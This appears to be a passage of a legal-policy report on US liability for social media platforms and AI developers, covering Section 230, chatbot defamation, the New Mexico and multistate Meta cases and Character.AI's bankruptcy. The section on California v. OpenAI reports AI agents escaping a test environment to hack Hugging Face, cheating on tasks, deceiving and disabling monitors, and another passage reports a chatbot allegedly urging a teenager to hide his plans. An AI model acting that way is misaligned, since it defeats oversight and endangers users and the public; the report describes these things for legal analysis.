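Most disputes now concern the third condition, because claimants say they are suing over a product's design and not over anything a user posted. The leading case is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car ran off the road after reaching 123 miles per hour. One of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed his speed, and many users believed Snapchat would reward them for exceeding 100 miles per hour. The Ninth Circuit let the parents sue over the filter. Their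 claim would have been the same if nobody had sent a picture, so it did not depend on Snap's role as a publisher.

Infinite scroll is harder to separate from content because its only purpose is to display posts. Courts disagree about it because they read Section 230's phrase "treated as the publisher" in two ways. On the broad reading, Section 230 bars any claim that challenges an editorial choice, including how much to show and for how long. On the narrow reading, which comes from defamation law, it bars such a claim only if the claim is also based on something harmful in the content itself.

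In April 2026 the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court adopted the narrow reading and let the state's claims over infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and disappearing posts proceed. It reasoned that the published information "itself is not the source of the harm alleged". Goldman's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* quotes this passage and criticizes the ruling. Two weeks later the Nevada Supreme Court (2026) also refused to dismiss claims over Meta's designs. But Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal social media cases, had ruled in 2023 that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds, though she allowed others over weak parental controls and age checks.

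Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the US Supreme Court to overturn the Nevada decision, compares infinite scroll to a newspaper's choice of how many articles to print. It also notes that the statute's definition of a protected service includes tools that "pick", "choose" and "organize" content. This is a serious argument, since Congress is unlikely to have listed these functions while leaving companies liable for performing them. But on Meta's reading, a company could use the statute to defend almost any feature of an app that displays posts, even though Congress was responding to lawsuits over what the posts said.

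Meta counts eight courts on its side and four against. But it includes the Ninth Circuit among the eight without mentioning *Lemmon*, and the Fourth Circuit among the four even though that court threw out a suit over Facebook's algorithm in 2025.

Meta made a similar argument against the verdict for K.G.M., whose jury had to ignore the content she saw. Meta said she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Nobody would become addicted to a platform with no content, but whether this matters should depend on the injury. If a girl loses sleep because her feed never ends, other entertaining videos would have kept her awake just as well. If she develops an eating disorder after watching hundreds of videos that praise thinness, her claim is much closer to one for publishing those videos.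 A claimant with both injuries may have to separate them, which would be difficult.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court with the most social media cases, has not yet decided whether infinite scroll is protected. Meta and TikTok tried to appeal Gonzalez Rogers's rulings before trial, but the court's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) held in August that they must wait for a final judgment, because Section 230 is a defence to liability and not a right to avoid being sued. More than 3,000 federal lawsuits can therefore continue, according to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026). The Massachusetts court had read the same statute as giving a right to avoid suit, so it heard Meta's appeal early, then ruled against Meta.

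### Recommendations

Nylah Anderson was ten when TikTok's "For You" page, which recommends videos to each user, showed her a video of the "Blackout Challenge", a self-choking dare. She died trying it. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held that Section 230 did not protect the recommendation. The US Supreme Court had recently said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform can be expressing itself when it compiles other people's posts into a feed. The Third Circuit reasoned that if the selection was TikTok's own speech, it was not information provided by another, which is what Section 230 covers. The court suggested that TikTok might have been protected if Nylah had searched for the video herself.

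The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). Dylann Roof murdered nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015, and one victim's daughter alleged that Facebook's algorithm had radicalised Roof. Goldman's *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)* explains that the majority thought she could not show that the algorithm was dangerous without showing that it favoured one type of content over another. In October 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting*, 2025).

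In *Patterson v. Meta*, a case about the racist murders at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022, a New York appeals court agreed with the Fourth Circuit. Goldman (2025) notes in *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting* that the plaintiffs conceded they could not sue over the racist posts themselves, and that the majority rejected their attempt to sue the platforms as product designers. New York's highest court has taken up the case, and the Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) records a brief filed in July.

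Almost every service ranks or selects posts, so *Anderson* could leave Section 230 protecting little more than search results and chronological lists. Removing offensive posts, which Congress passed the law to encourage, is also a kind of selection. But under *M.P.*, a company would not be liable for knowingly sending a lethal dare to ten-year-olds.

### Answers a model writes

ChatGPT generated the message in which it allegedly urged Adam Raine to hide his plans from his family, although Adam supplied the prompts and other people wrote the text on which OpenAI trained the model. Section 230 does not protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating the information at issue, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that someone else provided the message. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230 as members of Congress, have both said that it does not cover generative AI.

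The best argument for protection compares a chatbot to a search engine. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man complained that Google's preview of a search result put his name next to the words "indecency with a child", which came from a different court case on the same page. A federal appeals court held that Google was immune because the words came from someone else and Google had only shortened the text automatically. A developer could argue its model does the same with smaller pieces of text from more sources. The statute's definition of a protected service includes tools that "digest" and "reorganize" content.

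This argument is reasonable when a chatbot accurately summarises a newspaper article that turns out to be false, but much weaker when the chatbot invents an accusation or encourages a particular user to act on his own plans.

*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. The court in *Garcia* did not decide whether Section 230 applied, because Character Technologies relied on the First Amendment instead.

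### Whether output is protected speech

The First Amendment limits damages as well as criminal penalties, since a large enough award can silence a speaker as effectively as a fine. Character Technologies argued that its chatbot's output was speech, and that users had a right to receive it regardless of who or what produced it. The second argument is stronger because it does not require a machine to have rights or intentions. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans who wanted to receive Communist propaganda from abroad, relying on their rights rather than those of the senders.

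Judge Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights. But at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She did not rule that the output was unprotected, and the case settled before she had to return to the question. The company probably had the better argument on this point. People get facts and ideas from chatbots, and a law that banned chatbots from criticising the president would threaten free speech.

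Even so, protected speech can sometimes lead to liability. A California court dismissed a suit by parents whose son shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's songs (*McCollum v. CBS*, 1988). But in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. ChatGPT's alleged replies to one boy about his own death are closer to the messages Michelle Carter sent her boyfriend than to Osbourne's songs, which were addressed to the public. The highest court in Massachusetts rejected Carter's First Amendment defence in 2019.

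Meta also invokes the First Amendment to defend its designs. It argues that the Nevada court contradicted itself by treating infinite scroll as Meta's own choice, and so outside Section 230, while denying that this choice was expression. The two positions are consistent for some features, such as Snapchat's speed filter, which was Snap's own work and expressed very little. Meta's argument is stronger for features that display users' opinions. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit held that California could not require platforms to hide like counts from minors by default.

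*Moody* does not settle the matter, because the Supreme Court expressly did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour. *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* (Calvert, 2026) describes lower courts as still working out how the decision affects algorithms and Section 230.

Liability can suppress lawful speech even when the legal standard is sensible. A chatbot company held strictly liable for its answers might refuse medical questions even if the answers did far more good than harm, because it would pay for the harm but receive little of the benefit. Under negligence, the company could answer without risking liability if it knew that a jury would consider the answer reasonable. If it doesn't know, its chatbot may give only a helpline number to a teenager who asks how to help a suicidal friend.

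### False statements about people

Defamation law already tries to limit this effect. An American claimant must show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about her to someone else and was at fault. For a private person, negligence is generally enough. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official has had to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the risk, and courts later extended that rule to public figures. That standard is hard to apply to a chatbot because the user may see the statement before anyone at the company does.

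The first major US ruling on a chatbot's false statements favoured the developer. In 2023 ChatGPT told Fred Riehl, a journalist, that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Riehl soon found that this was untrue and did not publish it. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because Riehl had seen warnings about errors and had not believed the accusation. Walters also failed to prove fault or any damages.

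Other cases ended before a court decided whether the output was defamatory. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft because its Bing search engine mixed up his biography with that of a convicted terrorist with a similar name, and a court sent the dispute to arbitration in 2024. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta after its chatbot falsely placed him at the Capitol riot of January 2021. Meta settled in August 2025 and took him on as an adviser on political bias in AI. He sued Google over other false statements that October.

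Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, seems to have a better case than Walters did. It sued Google in 2025, alleging that customers cancelled contracts after an AI summary wrongly reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. If customers did cancel for that reason, they believed the summary, and Wolf River can show how much money it lost as a result.

In June 2026 a German court held that Google's AI summaries were Google's own statements and that it was liable for false ones. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The court rejected the defence that users can check the answers and know that AI makes mistakes. American courts may give more weight to warnings about such mistakes, as the Georgia judge did. But a warning works better on a journalist who is already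 suspicious than on someone who glances at the top of a search page to find a reliable electrician.

Schneier supports the ruling, arguing that a company that hired people to write the same summaries would be liable for their mistakes. A Canadian tribunal applied similar reasoning in 2024, when it held Air Canada to a discount that its chatbot had promised a customer. Schneier assumes an error rate of 10% and more than five trillion searches a year, and calculates that Google could be producing 16,000 wrong summaries a second. This estimate is too high because not every search produces a summary. Most errors also defame nobody, but some are very serious. Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, is suing Google in Ontario over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender.

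Once someone complains, a company can easily block answers about them, though this may remove true information too. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT would not write several people's names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over a false claim that he had been to prison. The block also stopped ChatGPT from naming anyone else called Brian Hood.

### Keeping, narrowing or repealing Section 230

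Supporters of Section 230 worry most about the cost of lawsuits that online services would eventually win. EFF, a digital rights group, warns that the Ninth Circuit's decision will encourage services to remove posts after baseless legal threats, filter speech in advance or stop hosting it. A forum run by volunteers cannot afford years of litigation as Meta can. Veoh, a video site, defeated a copyright claim by Universal Music in 2009 and filed for bankruptcy the next year, blaming legal costs among other things. Section 230 does not cover copyright, so Veoh's case gives some idea of what a small service might face without the law's protection.

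Congress has narrowed the protection once, in 2018, by removing it for some claims about sex trafficking. Within days of the Senate's vote, Craigslist, a site for classified advertisements, closed its personals section, which included lawful dating advertisements. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2021 that prosecutors had used the criminal offence created by the 2018 law only once. The change suppressed some lawful speech, and there is little evidence that it achieved much in court.

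Opponents of this protection point to harms that a company could easily have prevented. Two young men allege that Twitter, now X, left up sexual images of them as children after one of them reported the images. According to Mealey's *High Court Distributes Petition For Conference In CDA Violations Suit Against X* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held the company immune from their federal claims and some of their product liability claims. An employee who looked at the report could have recognised the problem in minutes. A company that pays no damages for such harm has less reason to hire people to review reports, although angry users and advertisers may still give it a reason to do so.

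Protection could instead end once a service receives a complaint. This would help in the X case and would put little burden on a service if most complaints were honest. But a restaurant could get a bad review removed by calling it false, because the service would gain almost nothing by defending the reviewer. A rule limited to material that is illegal on its face, such as sexual images of children, would be much harder to abuse.

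In December 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill became law, which would pressure companies to negotiate a replacement. Repeal would not make services liable for every harmful post, since claimants would still have to prove a tort and the First Amendment would still apply. But unless the replacement protected moderation, repeal would bring back the problem Prodigy faced, when moderating users' posts exposed it to liability for them.

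A narrower bill from Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly would require large platforms to take reasonable care that their recommendation algorithms do not cause physical injury or death. It would resolve the conflict between *Anderson* and *M.P.* in favour of claimants like Nylah's mother, while leaving ordinary hosting protected. A bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2023 would have excluded generative AI from Section 230, but Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it without a full vote. It would probably have changed less than its supporters hoped, because text that a model generates is unlikely to qualify for protection anyway.

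The central sentence of Section 230 was unchanged when the Ninth Circuit quoted it in August 2026, and any bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The Supreme Court could act sooner. MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026) reports that Meta asked the Court in August to review the Massachusetts and Nevada decisions. But Meta has since agreed to settle with nearly every state, and if those settlements end both cases, the justices will have to wait for another case.

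## Lawsuits by states and school districts over widespread harm

Even when neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment protects a company, people with small losses have little reason to sue it. Suppose a chatbot company falsely advertises that it deletes every conversation after a day, and a million subscribers each pay $2 more than they would have if they had known the truth. The company gains $2 million, but each subscriber loses only $2, which would pay for 24 seconds of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour.

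A class action, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone in the same position, can combine such claims. But many companies' terms require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator one at a time. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a California rule against such terms. Claims are also hard to combine when the harm, such as depression, varies from person to person.

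A state never agreed to the company's terms, and it can sue over everyone's losses at once. Consumer protection statutes let it collect civil penalties from a company that deceives its customers. Public nuisance law lets it ask a court to make the company stop a harm to the community and pay to remedy it. School districts and other public bodies can also try to recover money they spent dealing with the harm.

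### Penalties per violation

New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each wilful violation, regardless of how much anybody lost. The table shows the resulting penalties if a court counts each deceived person as one violation.

| People deceived | Total harm | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 subscribers who each lose $2 | $2,000 | $5 million |
| 1 million subscribers who each lose $2 | $2 million | $5 billion |
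| 100 patients who each lose $100,000 | $10 million | $500,000 |

The subscribers' company could owe 2,500 times the harm it did, while the patients' company would owe a twentieth of the harm it did. The 1/p multiplier could justify the larger penalty only if the company expected to pay in about one of every 2,500 cases. The total also depends on how the court counts violations. A false advertisement that deceived a million people could count as one violation, as a million if the court counts each person, or as ten million if each person saw it ten times and the court counts each viewing.

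In 2026 two New Mexico juries counted Meta's violations and reached very different totals. The state filed the first case in December 2023, accusing Meta of misrepresenting its platforms' dangers to children. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), jurors had to count one violation for each person under 18 who used a platform because they were not properly informed of its risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been. In March the jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty for each, a total of $375 million. The count was plausible because Instagram averaged about 180,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state between 2018 and 2024.

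The second case concerned Facebook's statements about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that the jury found about 43.9 million violations, roughly 20 for every resident of New Mexico. The maximum penalty was nearly $219.5 billion. In October Judge Francis Mathew ruled that the violations justified the maximum, but he cut the total to $25 billion, about $570 per violation. He pointed to 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years. For example, Facebook had promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but it notified the users of only two apps out of thousands.

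Meta had asked Mathew to limit the penalty to $3.45 billion. It argued that a massive fine would violate constitutional protections against excessive fines, and that the state had not shown that any New Mexican saw, relied on or suffered from the statements. In *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) report that legal experts think Meta has a strong basis for a reduction on appeal. That summer Meta had paid 46 other states and two territories a total of $459 million to settle their cases, an average of less than $10 million each. Settlements usually cost less than verdicts, but a gap this large is probably due more to how the jury counted violations than to greater harm to New Mexicans.

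Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, wants legislators to update the Act, whose $5,000 cap has not risen in more than 50 years. If the cap had kept up with inflation, the first penalty would have been about $3 billion, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). The same eightfold increase would have raised the maximum in the second case to more than $1.7 trillion, so a clear rule on what counts as a violation seems more urgent than a higher cap. The people Meta deceived receive nothing directly from these penalties, which Torrez says the state constitution dedicates to school construction and other capital projects.

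### Social media as a polluting factory

After the jury's verdict in the children's case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the state's public nuisance claim without a jury. A nuisance is public if it interferes with a right that the public shares. For example, polluting a stream is a public nuisance if it kills the fish in a river where anyone may fish, but if it only stops fifty landowners from using the water on their land, they have private claims.

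Meta compared its platforms to a polluting factory. It argued that a court could order the factory to stop its emissions and repair the damage, but not to close, change its product or treat illnesses it had not caused. Judge Biedscheid accepted the analogy and ruled against Meta on 6 August 2026. He treated Facebook and Instagram as the factory, their posts and advertisements as its product, and psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. He considered the harm public because it had spread to families, schools, hospitals and the police.

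New Mexico did not have to identify which children Meta had harmed. One of the state's experts, Zachary Ward, estimated from a state survey that 21% of New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. That percentage is too low for one of those children to win a lawsuit on it alone. The state could still win, because by Ward's estimate one in ten of all New Mexicans that age were affected.

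This makes the quality of the statistics crucial, and Ward's are open to doubt. He adjusted for other factors in the survey, but unhappy teenagers may simply use social media more. His estimate also covers every platform, not just Meta's. Meta's experts testified that studies do not definitively show that social media causes such harm. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together, including testimony from doctors and teachers. He held that Meta's contribution was substantial even though other companies and hardships had also contributed.

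New Mexico had asked for $3.712 billion to fund a 15-year programme, according to Top Class Actions (2026). Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening. He shortened the programme to five years because a longer one would treat harms that did not yet exist. He also excluded funding for new hospitals or clinics and reduced the award to account for other companies' share of the responsibility. Five years at the requested annual rate would have cost about $1.24 billion, so these other changes cut that amount by more than half. The final figure is hard to check because the judgment refers to Meta's market share but gives no percentage.

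IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* likens the money to funding for an environmental clean-up. The money is not compensation, because New Mexico generally does not allow damages for a nuisance defined by statute.

Biedscheid also ordered Meta to change its service for New Mexicans under 18. It must stop most push notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them, and limit each user to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, or about three hours a day. It must also prevent its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with these users. But PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) points out that the orders cover only one state and set no deadline for the safeguards. Meta has said it will appeal.

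The judge did not order changes to infinite scroll, autoplay or recommendation algorithms, although he found that they contribute to compulsive use. Such an order might have violated Section 230 and the First Amendment, and it would have put Meta at a disadvantage to rivals that kept the same features. He also declined to require strict proof of age from users around 13, partly because a federal privacy law restricts the collection of children's data. He wrote that legislatures and the executive needed to solve these problems.

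### The August settlements

Later that month, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in federal court in Oakland. They were the first of 29 states that had sued it together in 2023, accusing it of designing addictive features, hiding the dangers and collecting young children's data without their parents' consent. The states had not officially said how much money they wanted. Meta said in a court filing that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, which legal experts called unlikely, if not impossible (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

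Meta settled on 26 August, about a week into the trial. The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. Meta will pay them more than $12 billion over ten years, rising to as much as $17.1 billion. Texas settled separately for over $1 billion. Meta did not admit wrongdoing.

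The states will receive about 30% of the money only if Meta's rivals YouTube and TikTok adopt similar safety features and pay a matching amount between them, Newsday (2026) reported. New Mexico, which had already won its own case, is not part of the settlement. Florida also stayed out because its attorney general, James Uthmeier, thought the terms were too lenient. He called the payments "peanuts" compared with the harm.

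The agreement requires Meta to make several changes for users under 18:

- a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can lift
- no access between midnight and 6 am by default
- muted notifications during school hours by default
- hidden like counts by default
- no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery or extreme make-up
- the option of a feed that is not personalised, and of switching off autoplay

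Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved Meta's $17.1 billion deal after a hearing in which she pressed the lawyers on its details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Most of the deal's obligations last ten years, and an independent auditor will check Meta's compliance.

The filter ban largely reverses, for teenagers, the decision that Zuckerberg had defended to K.G.M.'s jury. EPIC, a privacy group, argues in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that most of the other changes resemble existing state laws or features Meta already claimed to offer. Meta may also still use data about teenagers' behaviour to hold their attention. The unpersonalised feed is optional unless a parent insists on it, and the teenagers who find the usual feed hardest to leave are probably the least likely to switch. But a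 court can now stop Meta from withdrawing these features, which Meta could have done at any time if they were voluntary.

### Whether the price deters

Paid in equal instalments over ten years, $17.1 billion would be $1.71 billion a year, or about 0.85% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Because later payments are worth less today, the total has a present value of about $13.2 billion at a 5% interest rate.

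These figures show that Meta can easily afford the settlement, but not whether doing the same thing again would be profitable. That depends on how much the disputed features earned. A company that expected to pay $1.71 billion a year for the features would drop them if they brought in an extra $500 million a year, but keep them if they brought in $5 billion. Meta is much better placed than the states to know which figure is closer to the truth.

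Meta's shares closed about 1% higher on the day of the settlement, probably because investors had feared something worse. Other companies may still take notice of the payment's size. Hong (2026) reports in *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger* that it is more than 12 times larger than the next-largest privacy settlement by a big technology company in the past four years.

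The way Meta pays also weakens its incentive to reduce teenagers' use of Instagram. In 1998 the largest American cigarette makers settled with 46 states and agreed to annual payments that rise and fall with cigarette sales, which work like a tax on each packet. Meta's payments depend instead on what YouTube and TikTok do, so Meta owes nothing more when teenagers spend an extra hour on Instagram. Any reduction in use has to come from the time limits or the fear of another lawsuit.

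### School districts

The states' settlements did not release the claims of school districts, which want to recover what they say they have spent on students' problems with social media. The suit by Breathitt County, a small rural district in Kentucky, was the bellwether, or test case, for about 1,200 similar suits in federal court. The district sought more than $60 million for a 15-year programme to counteract social media's effects on students' mental health and learning, according to Ortutay's *Meta settles social media addiction case brought by rural Kentucky school district*. In May 2026, weeks before the trial, it settled with TikTok, Snap, YouTube and Meta on undisclosed terms. The school district in Tucson, Arizona, is due to go to trial next, in January 2027, according to Daily Journal's *Meta reaches settlement before first federal social media addiction bellwether trial* (2026).

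Breathitt requested $60 million. If each of the 1,200 districts received that much, the total would be $72 billion, more than four times what Meta may pay the 47 states, but no jury has decided what such a claim is worth. Courts have also often refused to let public bodies charge a wrongdoer for ordinary services. In *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway* (1983), for example, the Ninth Circuit held that a city could not recover the cost of its emergency response to a train derailment.

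Proof will also be difficult. Gonzalez Rogers plans to tell jurors that they cannot hold the companies liable for content, so a school may have to separate the disruption caused by constant notifications from that caused by a cruel post. The states have also earmarked settlement money for young people's mental health, and a court would have to ensure Meta did not pay twice for the same counselling.

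### *California v. OpenAI*

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI for nuisance and deception, after the company's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

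Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He alleges that OpenAI built and tested models that ignored instructions, cheated on tasks and tried to deceive the systems monitoring them. A developer that knew this should have expected that a model might leave a test environment. Bonta also cites OpenAI's reports that its agents could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI published these months after the break-in, so they are better evidence of a continuing danger than of what it should have foreseen in July.

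The nuisance claim is that OpenAI's practices could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. The break-in alone would be a weak basis for it, because Hugging Face is a single company that can sue for its own losses. California therefore needs to show a danger to the wider public. That would require a judge in San Francisco to estimate the risk of an attack that hasn't happened, whereas Biedscheid heard evidence about children who were already ill.

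The deception claim avoids that problem. Bonta says OpenAI's promises about safety and security were false, and he can try to prove this from what the company knew when it made them. A specific promise, such as a commitment to run a particular test, would be much easier to disprove than a general statement that OpenAI takes safety seriously.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. Those profits will be hard to measure because the agents were taking part in a test rather than serving customers. The state might instead try to calculate how much OpenAI saved by leaving out safeguards.

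OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. The first argument could hurt OpenAI's defense, since a danger known to every lab is easier to foresee. It works better as an argument about the remedy. An order that slowed only OpenAI could send its customers to developers with the same problem, much as a ban on infinite scroll for Meta alone could have sent teenagers to TikTok.

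### Where public nuisance stops

Defendants have long complained that public nuisance has no clear limits. New Mexico's statute applies to "anything affecting any number of citizens" that injures public health, safety, morals or welfare, if the defendant acts knowingly and without lawful authority. Biedscheid reasoned that the harm was public because it had spread to schools, hospitals and the police. That reasoning would not exclude claims over burgers and beer, which also affect many citizens, because obesity and drunkenness burden hospitals just as depression does.

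The judge's requirement that the conduct be unreasonable is a better limit. He relied partly on the jury's finding that Meta had broken a consumer protection law 75,000 times, and a brewer that is honest about its beer would have no such violations. But he also held that the state had proved unreasonable conduct even without the verdict, so a later court could apply his reasoning to a company that had deceived nobody.

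State courts disagree about whether nuisance law should cover products. Rhode Island's Supreme Court rejected a suit against makers of lead paint in 2008, while a California appeals court largely upheld a similar one in 2017. Biedscheid relied on the California decision. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law did not cover making, marketing and selling a lawful product. A company may therefore be liable for an app in one state but not for the same app in another.

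### Rules without a legislature

The multistate settlement sets rules for most American teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram, and no legislature voted on them. A legislature might not have been able to impose some of them, such as hiding like counts, which the Ninth Circuit had refused to let California require. Meta can agree to give up its own First Amendment rights, but the teenagers who want to read or post after midnight took no part in the settlement.

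The terms about YouTube and TikTok are harder to defend. The states receive more money if these two companies, which are outside the agreement, accept similar restrictions, so officials have a financial reason to press Meta's competitors to follow rules that Meta helped write. Those rules may be good for children, but a legislature could at least have heard from the competitors before adopting them.

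The states can reasonably reply that voters elect most state attorneys general, both parties supported the settlement, and a federal judge reviewed it. JURIST notes that the settlement expressly does not set a legal standard of care outside the participating jurisdictions. Legislators can also pass rules for the whole industry, which no single settlement can do. In its briefing *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the New Mexico Department of Justice asks the state's legislators to require the age verification that Biedscheid had declined to order.

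## Harms larger than a company can pay, and the role of insurance

Meta can spread a $17.1 billion settlement over ten years with little effect on its finances. Most companies could never pay that much. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages it may owe. Such a defendant has less reason to be careful, and its victims don't receive all the money they are owed.

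### Nine-tenths of the loss

Shavell analysed how being unable to pay for all the harm it might cause weakens a company's incentive to take care in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose an AI developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose only the $10 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year. A safeguard costing $200 million a year that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $500 million a year but the developer's expected loss by only $50 million, so the developer leaves it out.

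The developer also has too little reason to stop. If the dangerous system earns $300 million a year, the developer will keep running it, although the expected harm is more than three times as large. Neither strict liability nor multiplying damages by 1/p changes this, because a court can't collect more than the developer has.

Real managers may worry about a 1% chance of ruin more than this arithmetic suggests, because many have most of their wealth and reputation tied up in one company. But founders who expect to transform the world may worry less.

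The largest companies have much more to lose. Alphabet and Microsoft are worth trillions of dollars, enough to pay for almost any accident that has reached a court, but a catastrophe could still exceed their means. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million when it assesses safety rules. At that rate, a pandemic that killed a million people would do over $13 trillion of harm. A company's market value also depends on its expected profits, which might disappear after such a disaster. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" liability unfair.

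### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A company can become judgment-proof without causing a catastrophe. Character Technologies, the company Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes its chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The lawsuits were probably not the main cause. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company considered its legal costs enormous but believed its business was unsustainable even without them. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company's revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month and that by August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

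Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. At auction in December 2026, one bidder offered just over $32 million for the platform, and Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of its intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The bids total about a twentieth of the 2023 valuation. A court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owes more than $50 million.

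The families who had already sued were in a better position than these figures suggest, because they had also sued Google. Fortune (2026) reported that Google and Character.AI agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several of the suits without admitting liability. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) also lists Character.AI's two founders among the defendants likely to settle. Garcia's case formally ended in October, the month of the bankruptcy, according to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026). The settlement terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much Google paid or whether Character.AI still owes any family money.

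People with unsettled claims will find it harder to get paid. Bankruptcy automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. The company also wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, injured people will generally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds, not from the buyer. Lenders with a claim on particular assets are paid first. If $20 million were left for other creditors who were owed $100 million, a family with a $5 million award would receive $1 million.

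Shareholders may also take money out of a company before victims know they have a claim. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal to license Character.AI's technology and hire its founders, and much of the money went to shareholders. Creditors can usually recover such payments only if the company was already in financial trouble or meant to cheat them.

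Another remedy, excluding sensitive data and the models the company trained on it from the sale, might protect users' privacy, but it would leave less to sell, so creditors could receive even less. According to Jones, state attorneys general asked the court for this exclusion and cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had made companies destroy such models. The company says the buyer of the platform will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

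The prospect of damages may still have influenced Character.AI. In November 2025, when it was already losing money, the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Regulators were also pressing it, so the change can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

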